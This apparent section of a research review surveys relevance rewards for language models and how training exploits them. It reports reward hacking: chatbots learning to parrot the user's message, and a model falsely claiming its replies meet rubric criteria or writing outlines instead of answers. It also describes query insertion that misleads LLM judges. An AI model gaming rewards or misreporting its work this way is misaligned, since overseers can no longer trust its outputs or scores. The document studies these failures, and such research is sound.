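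Even after the repair, the echoed message scored higher than the true reply on average, though the gap had shrunk from 0.15 to 0.09. It had dropped in the rankings mainly because other candidates now scored above it. Some echoes are also good replies, so it is reasonable that the repaired model still ranked "Hello" third among its answers to "Hello".

In this test, the candidates always included an exact echo, whereas a language model in training may rarely write one. But the cause of the problem applies beyond Replika. If a scorer learns relevance only by telling real answers from off-topic ones, its training doesn't teach it to mark down an echo.

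### Increasing similarity on purpose

If similarity to the user's message is a good measure of relevance, making a chatbot's replies more similar to that message should make them better. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested this by changing how a small chatbot chose its words. At each step, the program added a bonus to the log-probability of every possible next word. The bonus was a weight multiplied by the cosine similarity between the word's embedding and the embedding of the other person's last message. A higher weight pushed the chatbot towards words related to that message.

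When asked whether it often went out for coffee, the unmodified chatbot replied that it did when it was not playing the piano. With the similarity bonus given a weight of 5, it wrote "I do, usually at starbucks." With a weight of 11, it wrote "Not often, usually with drinks, espresso, latte, tea, etc." The replies' similarity to the question rose from −0.02 to 0.40 and then 0.72. The strongest pressure produced a list of related words rather than a copy of the question, perhaps partly because the bonus applied to each word separately, so any word about coffee helped. The chatbot also had controls to reduce repetition, so the experiment was a weak test of whether similarity alone leads to copying.

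More than 100 people then chatted with each version and rated it. None of the weights tried (−10, 5, 10 and 13) got better ratings than no bonus. This surprised the researchers, who had looked through 100 examples and judged that a weight of 5 made the chatbot less likely to ignore the user. The people who chatted with that version rated it a slightly worse listener than the one with no bonus, and gave it a lower score for making sense, 3.41 out of 4 compared with 3.70. The researchers suggest that it took more risks by using rarer words, and that the raters minded slight nonsense more than bland or unrelated replies. Current models write far more fluently and might raise similarity without losing sense, so these ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge the result.

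A more recent experiment put similarity to the prompt into a training reward. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give varied answers to the same prompt. They sampled several replies, embedded them, and gave a bonus when the embeddings pointed in different directions. On school maths problems, they combined this bonus with a reward for a correct final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated material, such as a second maths problem, which made its replies more varied without affecting the reward for correctness.

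The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity bonus by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the reply, so that irrelevant filler would reduce the bonus. Instead, the model wrote a correct answer followed by filler they called "superficially related to the prompt". In their example, the model correctly solved a problem about how much time Bobby spends on lunch and breaks, then made up and solved another about Bobby walking his dog. The made-up problem ended with the original prompt's instruction to think step by step, copied word for word.

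This is direct but limited evidence that a model can exploit a reward for similarity to the prompt, and that it may copy parts of the prompt when it does. The researchers give one example and no rates, and similarity was only one factor in the reward. The diversity bonus also discouraged plain copying, because replies that all repeated the same question would have had nearly identical embeddings. A reward for similarity alone would lack this safeguard. The problem did not appear when the researchers replaced the reward for a correct final answer with a reward model that judged the whole reply.

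### Where similarity to a reference helped

Comparing the embedding of a model's answer with that of a good reference answer has produced better results. In *Shaping Explanations*, Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain answers to questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. The main reward was the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the model's explanation and one written by a tutor. Any two explanations tended to score high, so the researchers subtracted the model's similarity to an average text from the dataset, which left little reward for merely sounding like an explanation. The model also earned rewards for answering correctly, using the right format and writing out its reasoning.

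Three language models then judged pairs of explanations, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which can be converted into expected win rates. The model trained on embeddings got 1554, a version trained on ROUGE-L got 1507, and the baseline got 1467. On the usual Elo scale, the embedding model would win about 57% of its comparisons with the ROUGE-L model and 62% with the baseline. Adding ROUGE-L to the embedding reward lowered the rating slightly, to 1542. In a separate comparison, the embedding and ROUGE versions were almost equally accurate on reasoning questions, at 58.1% and 58.0%, so the embedding model's advantage was in its explanations. The researchers did not report how often each model restated the question.

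The effect also depends on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* compares two models trained on Tibetan tasks, one rewarded for similarity to a reference and the other trained to imitate the references. A language model judge chose the first model's headlines over the second's, by 51.2% to 35.1%, but chose the second model's translations between Tibetan and Chinese, by 59.2% to 33.5%. Headlines can take many forms, so a reward that allows different wording helps more with them.

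This experiment also needed a safeguard. The embedding model covered both languages and was trained to place a sentence close to its translation, so an untranslated copy of the source could in principle score well. The researchers found that the translation model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese unless they also rewarded it for keeping to one script. When the reward combined BLEU and embedding similarity, removing the script reward cut the similarity of the translations to their references from 0.62 to 0.23.

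### Negation

Reply B accepts a false premise and Reply C rejects it. Much of that difference depends on the word "not", which similarity scores often give very little weight.

ROUGE-L gives "not" the same weight as any other word. For example, the reply "Einstein did fail mathematics at school; he was never good at it" contradicts both claims in the reference "Einstein did not fail mathematics at school; he was always good at it." It still scores 0.88, higher than the correct Reply C.

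Embeddings can have a similar weakness. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have a high cosine similarity. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example from the embedding model SONAR. Two long sentences about research grants, identical except that one said funding "may" be available and the other "may very well" be, had a similarity of 0.96. When the researchers negated one of the sentences, the similarity was 0.98. The harmless rewording therefore lowered the score more than the reversal of meaning did. If the contradictory sentence's reward were likewise 0.02 higher than the harmless one's, training at a pressure of 10 would raise its relative odds by about 22%, since e^(10 × 0.02) is about 1.22.

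Mehta, Ojo and Curry (2026), in *Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system*, tested many scores on 500 answers that a language model had rewritten in different ways. They checked by hand whether each rewrite kept the original meaning. They then calculated each score's AUC, the probability that it ranks a rewrite with the same meaning above one with a changed meaning. Random guessing gives 0.5. On rewrites involving negation, two versions of BERTScore got 0.297 and 0.381, so they usually ranked the rewrite with the changed meaning higher. They explain that negation reverses a statement while leaving most of its words and their embeddings alike. A language model acting as judge did better, at 0.695.

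In the same test, a score that compared embeddings of whole sentences did better than chance on negation. But it failed on numbers, with an AUC of 0.111, because changing 100 to 101 barely alters a sentence's embedding.

Work on other kinds of embeddings helps explain why results differ. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) studied two models that match written descriptions with sounds, and found that their embeddings captured which sounds a description mentioned better than which one it said was absent. A negated description was at least as close to the same description without the negation as to a true paraphrase. In one model, adding or removing a negation changed the embedding only 12% as much as changing which sound the text mentioned.

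*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found a usable signal for "not" in the embeddings of a model that matches text with images. When the researchers subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for various concepts, the differences pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. An ordinary cosine comparison made poor use of this signal. If text embeddings work in the same way, further training could increase the signal's effect on similarity scores. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* takes this approach, training embedding models on contrasting sentences from a large language model.

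When a question has a false premise, a score that ignores "not" does not by itself push a model towards accepting the premise. If replies that accept the premise and replies that reject it get equal scores, the reweighting formula keeps their relative odds the same as in the base policy. Whether a model usually corrects the Einstein myth or usually repeats it, it would continue to do so.

In practice the scores will rarely be exactly equal, so incidental differences in wording can matter. At a pressure of 10, rewarding recall of the question's words would make Reply C about four times as likely relative to Reply B as it was before training, because C contains "did". Rewarding ROUGE-L against the question would instead make B about 39% more likely relative to C, because B is one word shorter. To find out whether such differences favour false premises overall, researchers would have to score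 pairs of replies to many questions, with one reply accepting the premise and the other rejecting it in similar length and wording.

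## Scores that ask whether the question can be recovered from the answer

Some relevance scores measure how easily the question could be guessed from the reply alone, rather than how similar the two texts are in words or embeddings. Researchers first applied this idea to chatbots that gave bland replies, and the Ragas relevance score is a modern version.

### Bland replies and backward models

Early neural chatbots often answered "I don't know" whatever the user had written. In an example from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), a chatbot trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles was asked "How old are you?" and gave "I don't know" a higher probability than "Twenty-five".

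A reply that fits almost any question gives little clue to which one the user asked. Li and colleagues built a score on this fact, using *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For a question x and a reply y, it compares the reply's probability after this question with its probability overall:

$$\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = \log p(y|x) - \log p(y)$$

"I don't know" is a likely reply to this question, but also to most others, so the difference log p(y|x) − log p(y) is small. By Bayes' theorem, this difference equals log p(x|y) − log p(x). When a developer compares several replies to one question, p(x) is the same for all of them, so the ranking depends only on p(x|y), the probability of the question given the reply.

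The researchers combined this with the ordinary probability of the reply, using a weight λ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\log p(y|x) + \lambda \log p(x|y)$$

To estimate p(x|y), they trained a *backward model*, a second network that learned from the same conversations with messages and replies swapped. They used the score only to choose among finished replies, because training on it would have been harder and they wanted to adjust λ without training a new network each time. On Twitter conversations, this selection raised the BLEU score from 4.31 to 5.22. It also made the replies more varied, raising the number of distinct word pairs per word written from 0.107 to 0.270.

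### Why copies score so well

A question is easiest to guess from a reply that contains it. Suppose a backward model has to predict the seven words of the Einstein question one at a time. The table uses invented probabilities for each correct word.

| Reply | Probability of each word | Probability of the whole question | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bland reply | 0.20 | 0.00001 | −11.3 |
| Good answer | 0.50 | 0.008 | −4.9 |
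| Copy of the question | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.4 |

The copy scores highest on either scale, but the choice of scale matters for training. With logarithms, the gap between the bland reply and the good answer (6.4) is larger than the gap between the good answer and the copy (4.5). With plain probabilities, the bland reply and the good answer both score close to zero, and only the copy gets a substantial reward.

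Useful restatement also raises these scores. "The capital of France is Paris" leaves little doubt about which question the user asked, whereas "Paris" alone could answer hundreds of questions.

The other term in Li and colleagues' score, p(y|x), penalizes answers that copy the question. People rarely answer a question by repeating it, so a model trained on their conversations should give a copy a low probability. A developer who rewards p(x|y) alone removes this penalty.

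### DialoGPT and the parroting model

In *DIALOGPT*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tried using the backward probability both to select replies and for training. Their chatbot, built at Microsoft, had learned from 147 million Reddit exchanges.

The chatbot wrote 16 replies to each message, and a backward model picked the one from which it could best predict the message. Three judges then compared replies to each of 2,000 messages. They found the selected reply more relevant than the ordinary one 52% of the time and less relevant 40% of the time. They also rated the selected replies more relevant than those of real Reddit users, by 48% to 43%. The researchers think this was because many human replies were erratic or relied on internet memes the judges didn't know. The selected replies were about 40% longer than the ordinary ones, perhaps because a longer reply contains more clues to the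 message.

The researchers trained a model with reinforcement learning, using the probability of the message given the reply as the reward. The reward rose steadily, but training easily produced what they call "a parroting model", which simply repeated the user's message.

This result is direct evidence that training on a relevance score can teach a model to echo, because the reward had no other term that could have caused the copying. But the account is a single paragraph that gives neither copying rates nor the number of runs, so it doesn't show how often or how quickly the collapse happens. The paper's formula also uses the plain probability, the scale on which a copy stands out most.

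### Why selection was safe and training was not

Selection can only choose from replies the chatbot already writes. The DialoGPT paper doesn't report how often the model echoed messages before training, but it was probably rare, since Reddit users seldom reply to a comment by repeating it. If one reply in 10,000 was a copy, and a copy was always chosen when present, selection from 16 replies would show the user a copy 0.16% of the time. The real figure may have been even lower, because the chatbot drew each token from its ten most likely candidates and so could begin a copy only if the message's first token was among them.

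Selection also draws from the same model for every message, whereas training changes the model that later samples come from. If a model were repeatedly trained to reproduce the winners of best-of-16 selection from its own samples, the share of copies would rise from 0.01% to 0.16%, 2.5%, 34% and 99.9% in four rounds. Zhang and colleagues used a different algorithm, but it also sampled from a policy that its earlier updates had changed.

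Two other features of the training probably encouraged copying. The researchers left "regularized" reinforcement learning to future work, which suggests that they had no penalty for drifting from the base policy. Without one, the optimisation pressure in the reweighting formula has no upper limit. Training could also approach a full copy in small steps, because a reply that repeats three words of the message makes the message easier to guess than a reply that repeats none.

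### Why earlier networks did not collapse

Zhang and colleagues say that the same kind of training had not led to parroting in *recurrent networks*, an older design that processes text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. DialoGPT is a *transformer*, the design behind most current language models, which can directly use every earlier token. The researchers suggest that transformers get stuck in solutions like parroting because they are more powerful.

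Another possible reason is that transformers copy more easily than recurrent networks. Li and colleagues noted in 2015 that a message influenced their recurrent network less as the reply grew longer, which would make a long copy difficult. Induction heads in transformers make it easy to continue a copy word by word.

The rewards sometimes differed as well. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a recurrent network by having two copies of it talk to each other. Half the weight in their reward went to this sum:

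$$\frac{1}{n_y}\log p(y|x) + \frac{1}{n_x}\log p(x|y)$$

Here x is the other speaker's last turn, and n_x and n_y are the numbers of words in x and y. The first term also depended on the turn before x. A quarter of the weight penalized replies that would draw a dull response, and the last quarter penalized turns that resembled the same speaker's previous one. If both speakers had echoed each other, each would soon have repeated itself and lost that last part of the reward.

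The results suggest that this network did not learn to echo the other speaker. The researchers ended a test conversation when a speaker gave a dull reply or when two consecutive turns by the same speaker shared more than 80% of their words. If both speakers had echoed each other, they would have met the second condition by the third turn. The trained network's conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for a system that only selected replies by mutual information.

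This experiment differed from DialoGPT's in both the network and the reward, so it can't show which one prevented parroting. The same reward might not prevent it in a transformer. The reward's first term is an average over the words of the reply, and once a transformer has started copying, each further word is likely, so only the first few words would lower the average.

Later papers also use backward models to select replies. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) chooses the best of N replies using a language model that works from reply to question. *LEDOM* (2025) does the same, and also scores the steps of unfinished solutions so that the system can drop a faulty line of reasoning early.

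### The Ragas score

An early page of Ragas documentation described the toolkit's relevance score as the chance of a language model generating the question from the answer. This is p(x|y) in words. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, estimate it indirectly. As explained earlier, the score is the average cosine similarity between the real question q and the questions q₁ to qₙ (usually three) that a language model writes from the answer alone:

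$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(q, q_i)$$

Because embeddings represent meaning, the recovered question doesn't have to match the original word for word. But the model can easily reuse an answer's wording in the questions it writes. GeneNetwork's *Answer Relevancy*, a file of prompts and outputs from a genetics project, includes an answer that calls air pollution "the most cited environmental factor" in the onset of asthma. The first question the model wrote for it reused that whole phrase. If the answer had been only "Air pollution", the model could have written questions about smog or lung disease.

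In the main example in the current Ragas documentation, the answer also restates the question. Asked when the first Super Bowl was, the system replies, "The first superbowl was held on Jan 15, 1967", and scores 0.917. The date alone would answer the question just as well, but nothing in it would lead the model to write a question about football.

Ragas has a separate rule for noncommittal answers. Each time the model writes a question, it also labels the answer as committal or noncommittal. The prompt in GeneNetwork's file defines noncommittal as "evasive, vague, or ambiguous" and gives "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" as examples. According to the documentation of a separate implementation of the metric, the score is zero if the model labels the answer noncommittal every time.

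### The Einstein replies under this score

The table gives plausible outcomes for the four replies to "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" and for a hedged correction, Reply E: "I'm not sure he did; his marks seem to have been good." These outcomes are inferred from how the score works, not measured.

| Reply | Question a model would probably recover | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | The same question | Near 1, or 0 if labelled evasive |
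| B (false answer) | Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school? | Near 1 |
| C (correction in the question's words) | Did Einstein fail mathematics at school? | High, but below B |
| D (correction in other words) | Is the story about his bad marks true? | Much lower |
| E (hedged correction) | Did he get good marks? | Low, or 0 if labelled noncommittal |

The zero rule may penalize a reply that only repeats the question, since that could count as evasive, but it would not penalize one that needlessly repeats the question and then answers it.

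The false answer probably scores highest because of the word "why". A model will usually recover a "why" question from a reply that gives a reason. Einstein did not fail, so any reply that gives a reason for his failure must accept the false premise. Reply C gives no reason, and a model would more naturally turn it into a yes-or-no question. If B scored 0.98 and C scored 0.90, training at a pressure of 10 would multiply the odds of B relative to C by about 2.2. This disadvantage for corrections comes from the form of the question, so an embedding model that handled "not" perfectly would not remove it.

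Reply D scores lower for another reason. The model that writes the questions isn't given the original question, so its input doesn't show whose marks D is about. A person in the conversation would understand D easily.

Reply E could score zero under the zero rule because it opens with one of the prompt's own examples of a noncommittal answer. The rest of the reply does take a position, so the labels might vary. If each of three labels had an independent 50% chance of being "noncommittal", all three would be, and E would score zero, one time in eight. Reply B is wrong but confident, so the rule is unlikely to give it a zero.

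*Answer relevance evaluation for LLM applications*, a guide from Langfuse, which makes tools for monitoring chatbots, argues that refusals and "I don't know" should score low even when refusing was right. Otherwise, a model that refused more and more often would still appear relevant. The guide recommends recording refusals as a separate number, so that developers can see both. This makes sense for monitoring, but if the relevance score were used alone as a training reward, it would reward a model for guessing instead of saying "I don't know".

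### How well the score has been tested

Es and colleagues compared their Ragas score with human judgement on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, they had ChatGPT write one normal answer and one deliberately incomplete answer, and annotators chose the more relevant one. The Ragas score matched the annotators' choices 78% of the time. ChatGPT's ratings of each answer from 0 to 10 matched them 52% of the time, and its direct picks of the better answer matched them 40% of the time.

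This test shows that the score can detect missing information. Es and colleagues also intend it to penalise redundant information, but the test included no deliberately redundant answers. A redundant restatement of the question should instead raise the score by making the question easier to recover.

Another evaluation system, *ARES* (2023), trains a judge for each task and was on average 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Ragas at evaluating answer relevance. That comparison measured overall accuracy, so it does not show how restating the question affects the scores.

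No published study appears to have tested the Ragas score on restated questions or trained a model on it, so its weakness for echo has been inferred but not measured. Researchers could easily measure it by scoring short answers, the same answers in full sentences that reuse the question, and bare copies of the question.

### The case for the score

Es and colleagues designed the score to evaluate systems, particularly those that use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program looks up documents and a language model answers from them. Comparing a few finished systems selects for high scores far less strongly than training a model on the score does. A developer comparing systems can also read the answers and notice if one system keeps repeating questions.

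The toolkit has a separate *faithfulness* score, which is the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved text supports. A language model splits the answer into statements and checks each one against that text. Suppose the system had retrieved a page about Einstein's excellent school marks. Reply B claims that he failed and that the lessons bored him. The page would support neither claim, so B would score 0 out of 2. It would support both claims in Reply C. In Es and colleagues' tests, this score agreed with human judgement 95% of the time.

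*ragR* (2026), a version of the toolkit for the programming language R, also argues for using several scores, because together they help developers tell whether a system retrieved the wrong documents or wrote a bad answer from the right ones.

Faithfulness would not stop a model from restating questions, because a model can add a restatement to a supported answer without adding an unsupported claim. Faithfulness also measures agreement with the retrieved text, which may be wrong. If the system had retrieved the 1935 newspaper column about Einstein's supposed failure, the false premise of Reply B would count as supported.

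## Trained judges: do they still pay for repetition?

A judge trained on examples of good replies might score an echo low, because people seldom answer a question by repeating it. Researchers have tested several kinds of trained judge, from small networks that rate chatbot replies to large language models that work through a checklist.

### Chatbots trained against learned metrics

Before large language models became common judges, researchers trained smaller networks to rate chatbot replies. In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) tested six learned metrics that score a reply from the preceding conversation, without a reference answer. They used each metric as the reward for the chatbot Blenderbot on three collections of conversations. They ran each of the 18 combinations ten times and examined the run with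 the highest reward.

All 18 of these runs ended in a strategy that people would easily recognise as bad. In some, the chatbot copied parts of the conversation, occasionally changing "you" to "I". In others, it gave much the same reply to everyone. In the rest, it inserted words from the conversation into a template, such as "i'm not sure if i'd like to", then a copied phrase, then "i'll let you know if i do."

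The table gives average scores on DailyDialog, one of the collections. Each metric has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Metric | Human reply | Copy of the conversation | Strategy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | 0.928 | 0.998 | Copying, 0.998 |
| USR word prediction | 0.409 | 0.811 | Fixed reply, 0.505 |
| USR combined | 7.904 | 9.429 | Template, 7.091 |
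| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 | Fixed reply, 0.985 |
| Blender language model | 0.183 | 0.233 | Fixed reply, 0.239 |
| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | Fixed reply, 0.435 |

Across the three collections, copies scored higher than human replies in 12 of the 18 combinations. Even the Blender language model, which was trained on real conversations, scored copies higher, perhaps because the rest of a copy is easy to predict once it has begun.

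Yet training ended in copying in only three of the 18 combinations, in a template in two, and in a fixed reply in 13. Copying wasn't always the best strategy available, but training often failed to find it even when it was. Under the word-prediction metric, a copy would have scored 0.811, but the chatbot settled on a fixed reply that scored 0.505. Deriu and colleagues suggest that limited exploration is part of the reason. A fixed reply may also be easier to learn, because every conversation reinforces the same words, whereas a copy needs different words each time. A high score for copying therefore doesn't predict which of a metric's flaws training will exploit.

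ATT was the only metric that consistently scored copies lower than human replies, but it was no safer as a reward. Training against it produced strings of exclamation marks and swear words, which scored hundreds of times higher than human replies on DailyDialog. ATT also agreed poorly with people's ratings of ordinary replies, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.39. The USR retrieval metric agreed much better, at 0.52 to 0.61, but gave copies almost the maximum score on two of the three collections. Good agreement with people on ordinary replies is therefore weak evidence that a metric won't reward copying.

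Trained dialogue metrics, like the Replika chatbot's networks, usually learn by telling real replies from random ones, which rarely share the conversation's words. Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, asked people to write irrelevant replies that reused the conversation's words. In one conversation, a man boasts that he can do 30 push-ups a minute, and an irrelevant reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute". Their own metric, trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges, separated good replies from random ones with 88.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 66.8% when the bad replies reused the conversation's words. After training on both kinds of bad reply, it reached 92.7% on the harder kind, which suggests that the weakness came largely from the training examples.

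### Language models as judges of search results

Large language models are trained on far more text before they are used as judges, and they can follow written instructions about what relevance means. Most tests of whether repetition misleads them come from research on search engines, where the model rates how well a passage answers a query. A common scale runs from 0 for an irrelevant passage to 3 for one dedicated to the query that contains the exact answer.

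Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared nine language models with human assessors. When a model wrongly labelled a passage as relevant, the passage often contained the query's words. The passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

To find out whether the query's words themselves caused the errors, the researchers inserted queries into passages that deserved a 0. Some passages were 100 random words, and others were real search results that both the model and the human assessors had rejected. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave the top score to about 26% of the random-word passages that contained the full query. The other two prompts reduced this error, and so did scattering the query's words through the passage. Inserting queries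 raised the judges' scores more often in real passages than in random-word ones, though GPT-4 usually raised the real passages only to 1. GPT-4o, a newer model, was much less affected by the inserted queries, especially in random-word passages.

The usual check, agreement with human assessors, didn't clearly reveal these errors. The simplest prompt agreed well with the assessors but did badly on the insertion tests. Alaofi and colleagues also point out that matching words can sway human assessors, so a judge trained to imitate people could learn the same bias.

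Inserting a query adds both its words and its meaning to a passage. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated the two by adding one of three sentences to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentences were:

- an answer that avoided the query's words, which said that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives
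- a sentence that contained "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of words grouped together
- the query itself.

The four judges were small open models. Most gave passages with the reworded answer a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. A 2 is arguably correct, because the usual scale gives that score to an answer hidden among extraneous information. Adding the query's words or the full query supplied no answer, so those passages still deserved a low score. Gemma, the most easily misled model, scored passages with the query's words about as high as those with the reworded answer. It scored passages with the full query even higher, giving most of them a 3. Qwen mostly gave a 0 when only the query's words were present, and Qwen and Mistral were fairly resistant to the full query.

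Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, found hardly any effect when they inserted queries at the start, middle or end of passages, sometimes repeating them up to three times. GPT-4o gave a score of 3 to at most 0.2% of these passages. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave a 3 to at most 0.8%, and a 2 or higher to at most 4.7%. Inserting only the query's keywords was the one exception. With the keywords at the end of scrambled text, Llama gave 22.3% of the passages a 2 or higher.

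Differences in method explain much of the disagreement:

- **Models.** GPT-4o resisted inserted queries in both studies that tested it. The worst results came from GPT-4 and Gemma, which Tamber and Lin did not test.
- **Prompts.** GPT-4 made far fewer errors with two of Alaofi and colleagues' prompts than with the third. Yu and colleagues used variations of a single prompt, so Gemma might have done better with another.
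- **Passages.** Tamber and Lin used scrambled words or passages drawn at random from millions, which were usually about something else entirely. The other two studies also used search results that had come up for the query, where a judge can more easily mistake a related passage for an answer.
- **Scoring.** Tamber and Lin counted only scores of 2 or 3 as failures. Many of the errors that Alaofi and colleagues recorded were scores of 1.

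All three studies added a query to a bad passage, which resembles measuring a copy baseline, but none tested whether a good answer scores higher when it restates the question. Yu and colleagues also found that shortening a passage lowered its score even when its meaning stayed the same, so "The capital of France is Paris" might outscore "Paris" because it is longer. Tamber and Lin added a random, unrelated sentence to the start of relevant passages, and GPT-4o still gave 53% of them the top score. A judge that accepts an unrelated sentence probably won't penalise a needless restatement, which is at least on topic.

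### Reward models and shared words

Reward models learn from people's choices between whole replies, so they could learn to reward or penalise restatement, depending on what people prefer. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for such a bias in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. They measured overlap as the share of a reply's tokens that also appear in the question. They then sorted pairs of replies, in which one was known to be better, by whether the better reply had more or less overlap than the worse one.

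A reward model that favoured overlap would pick the better reply more often when that reply had more overlap. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model judged correctly.

| Reward model | Better reply has more overlap | Better reply has less overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GRM (2 billion parameters) | 92.2% | 89.9% |
| FsfairX (7 billion) | 79.5% | 82.5% |
| INF (70 billion) | 97.4% | 95.7% |
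| FsfairX with a length penalty | 86.7% | 86.0% |

Two of the models did slightly better when the better reply had more overlap, and FsfairX did slightly worse. All three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The percentages imply 346 pairs in the first group and 257 in the second. With groups of that size, GRM's 2.3-point gap is about one standard error, the typical size of a random fluctuation.

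The measure also depends on length, because it divides by the number of tokens in the reply. If a reply restates a seven-word question once and shares no other words with it, its overlap is 70% at ten words long and 7% at 100 words. Replies with more overlap therefore tend to be shorter, and FsfairX has a strong bias towards long replies. It picked the better reply 95% of the time when that reply was longer and 78% of the time when it was shorter. Adding a length penalty removed its apparent bias against overlap (last row).

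Even a clear gap would not show that these models reward restatement. A good reply may share words with the question because it addresses the question, and pairs containing such a reply may be easier to judge. A better test would score the same reply with and without a restated question. Counting shared words also can't detect other preferences that reward models may have learned from people, such as a preference for agreement.

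Shinoda and colleagues did measure overlap after training. They had the reward models rate five replies to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained the chatbot Gemma 2 to prefer the highest-rated reply to the lowest-rated one. Its average overlap barely changed, from 0.27 before training to between 0.27 and 0.29 afterwards, depending on the reward model, while its replies became 16% to 26% longer and used more bold text. The measure could still have missed some restatement, since a single restated question makes up little of a long reply.

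### Checklists and claims of compliance

Asking a judge to check specific points seems a natural way to stop a model earning rewards for empty repetition. A *rubric* is a checklist written for one question, with a weight w for each criterion. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and g is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A common form of the reward is

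$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

The denominator includes only positive weights, because some rubrics use negative weights to penalise mistakes.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) quote three criteria from a rubric for the question "How does the pH of water depend on temperature?" A reply earns 10 points for stating that pure water's pH depends on how warm it is and can differ from 7. It earns another 9 for explaining that the reaction that splits water into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should be reported with the temperature at which it was measured. If these were the only criteria, a reply that met the first and third would score 14/23, or 0.61. It would lose only 9 points for omitting the explanation, which is the scientific core of the answer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of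 adding up criteria, since a reply can make up for missing a critical one by meeting easier ones.

A strict judge would give a copy of the question zero, because a question states none of these facts. But just rephrasing the question as a statement, "The pH of water depends on temperature", covers half of the first criterion. A judge that accepted half would give that statement 10/23, or 0.43.

Wang, Shi and colleagues found a different shortcut in training. They first trained a small model to imitate replies from a larger one that had access to the rubrics. They then trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with another language model, Qwen3-32B, judging its replies against the rubrics. The small model never had access to the rubrics, but its replies increasingly claimed to meet them. Asked to derive a physics formula, it wrote that its answer was at least 7,000 words long and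 that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this reply full marks, but gave 0.648 to a reply from a differently trained model that actually set out formulas.

After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's replies for claims of this kind. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged replies, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote evidence for each content criterion. The average score across all replies fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The judge had been able to reject many of the claims, but its original instructions did not require it to.

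The small model probably learned to claim completeness during the imitation stage. The larger model was told to maximise its score without mentioning the rubric, but its replies may still have included such claims. In a second version, the small model wrote its own replies and learned from the probabilities that the larger model gave to each next token. After the same reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of its replies were flagged, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This fits the reweighting formula, in which a behaviour's growth depends on how common it was before the reward applied.

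The researchers also repeated the imitation stage without telling the larger model to maximise its score. The small model then learned to write outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote instructions such as "Provide a quantitative example" and ended by telling the reader to state clearly that defragmentation is unnecessary. The judge gave this reply 30 out of 30. The reply is close to an echo because much of it restates the task as a list of things to do. A search for such lists flagged 42.6% of the model's replies late in training, though it could also flag legitimate advice.

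*MetaRubric* (2026) describes tests that delete the part of a reply that meets a criterion, and finds that a judge can still give credit for that part afterwards. It adds that one undeserved award can reverse the direction of training. In the earlier GRPO example, with rewards of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the third reply is 0.075 above the mean, so training makes it more likely. If 0.2 of its reward came from missing content, its correct reward would be 0.3, which is 0.075 below the corrected mean, and training should have made it less likely.

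### When a better checklist score means a worse answer

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge's mistakes shape what a model learns. They trained a model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit.

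With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it ranged from 15% to 28% and did not increase. The stronger judge was much more expensive to run, and Mahmoud and colleagues note that cost is one reason developers still often train with weak ones.

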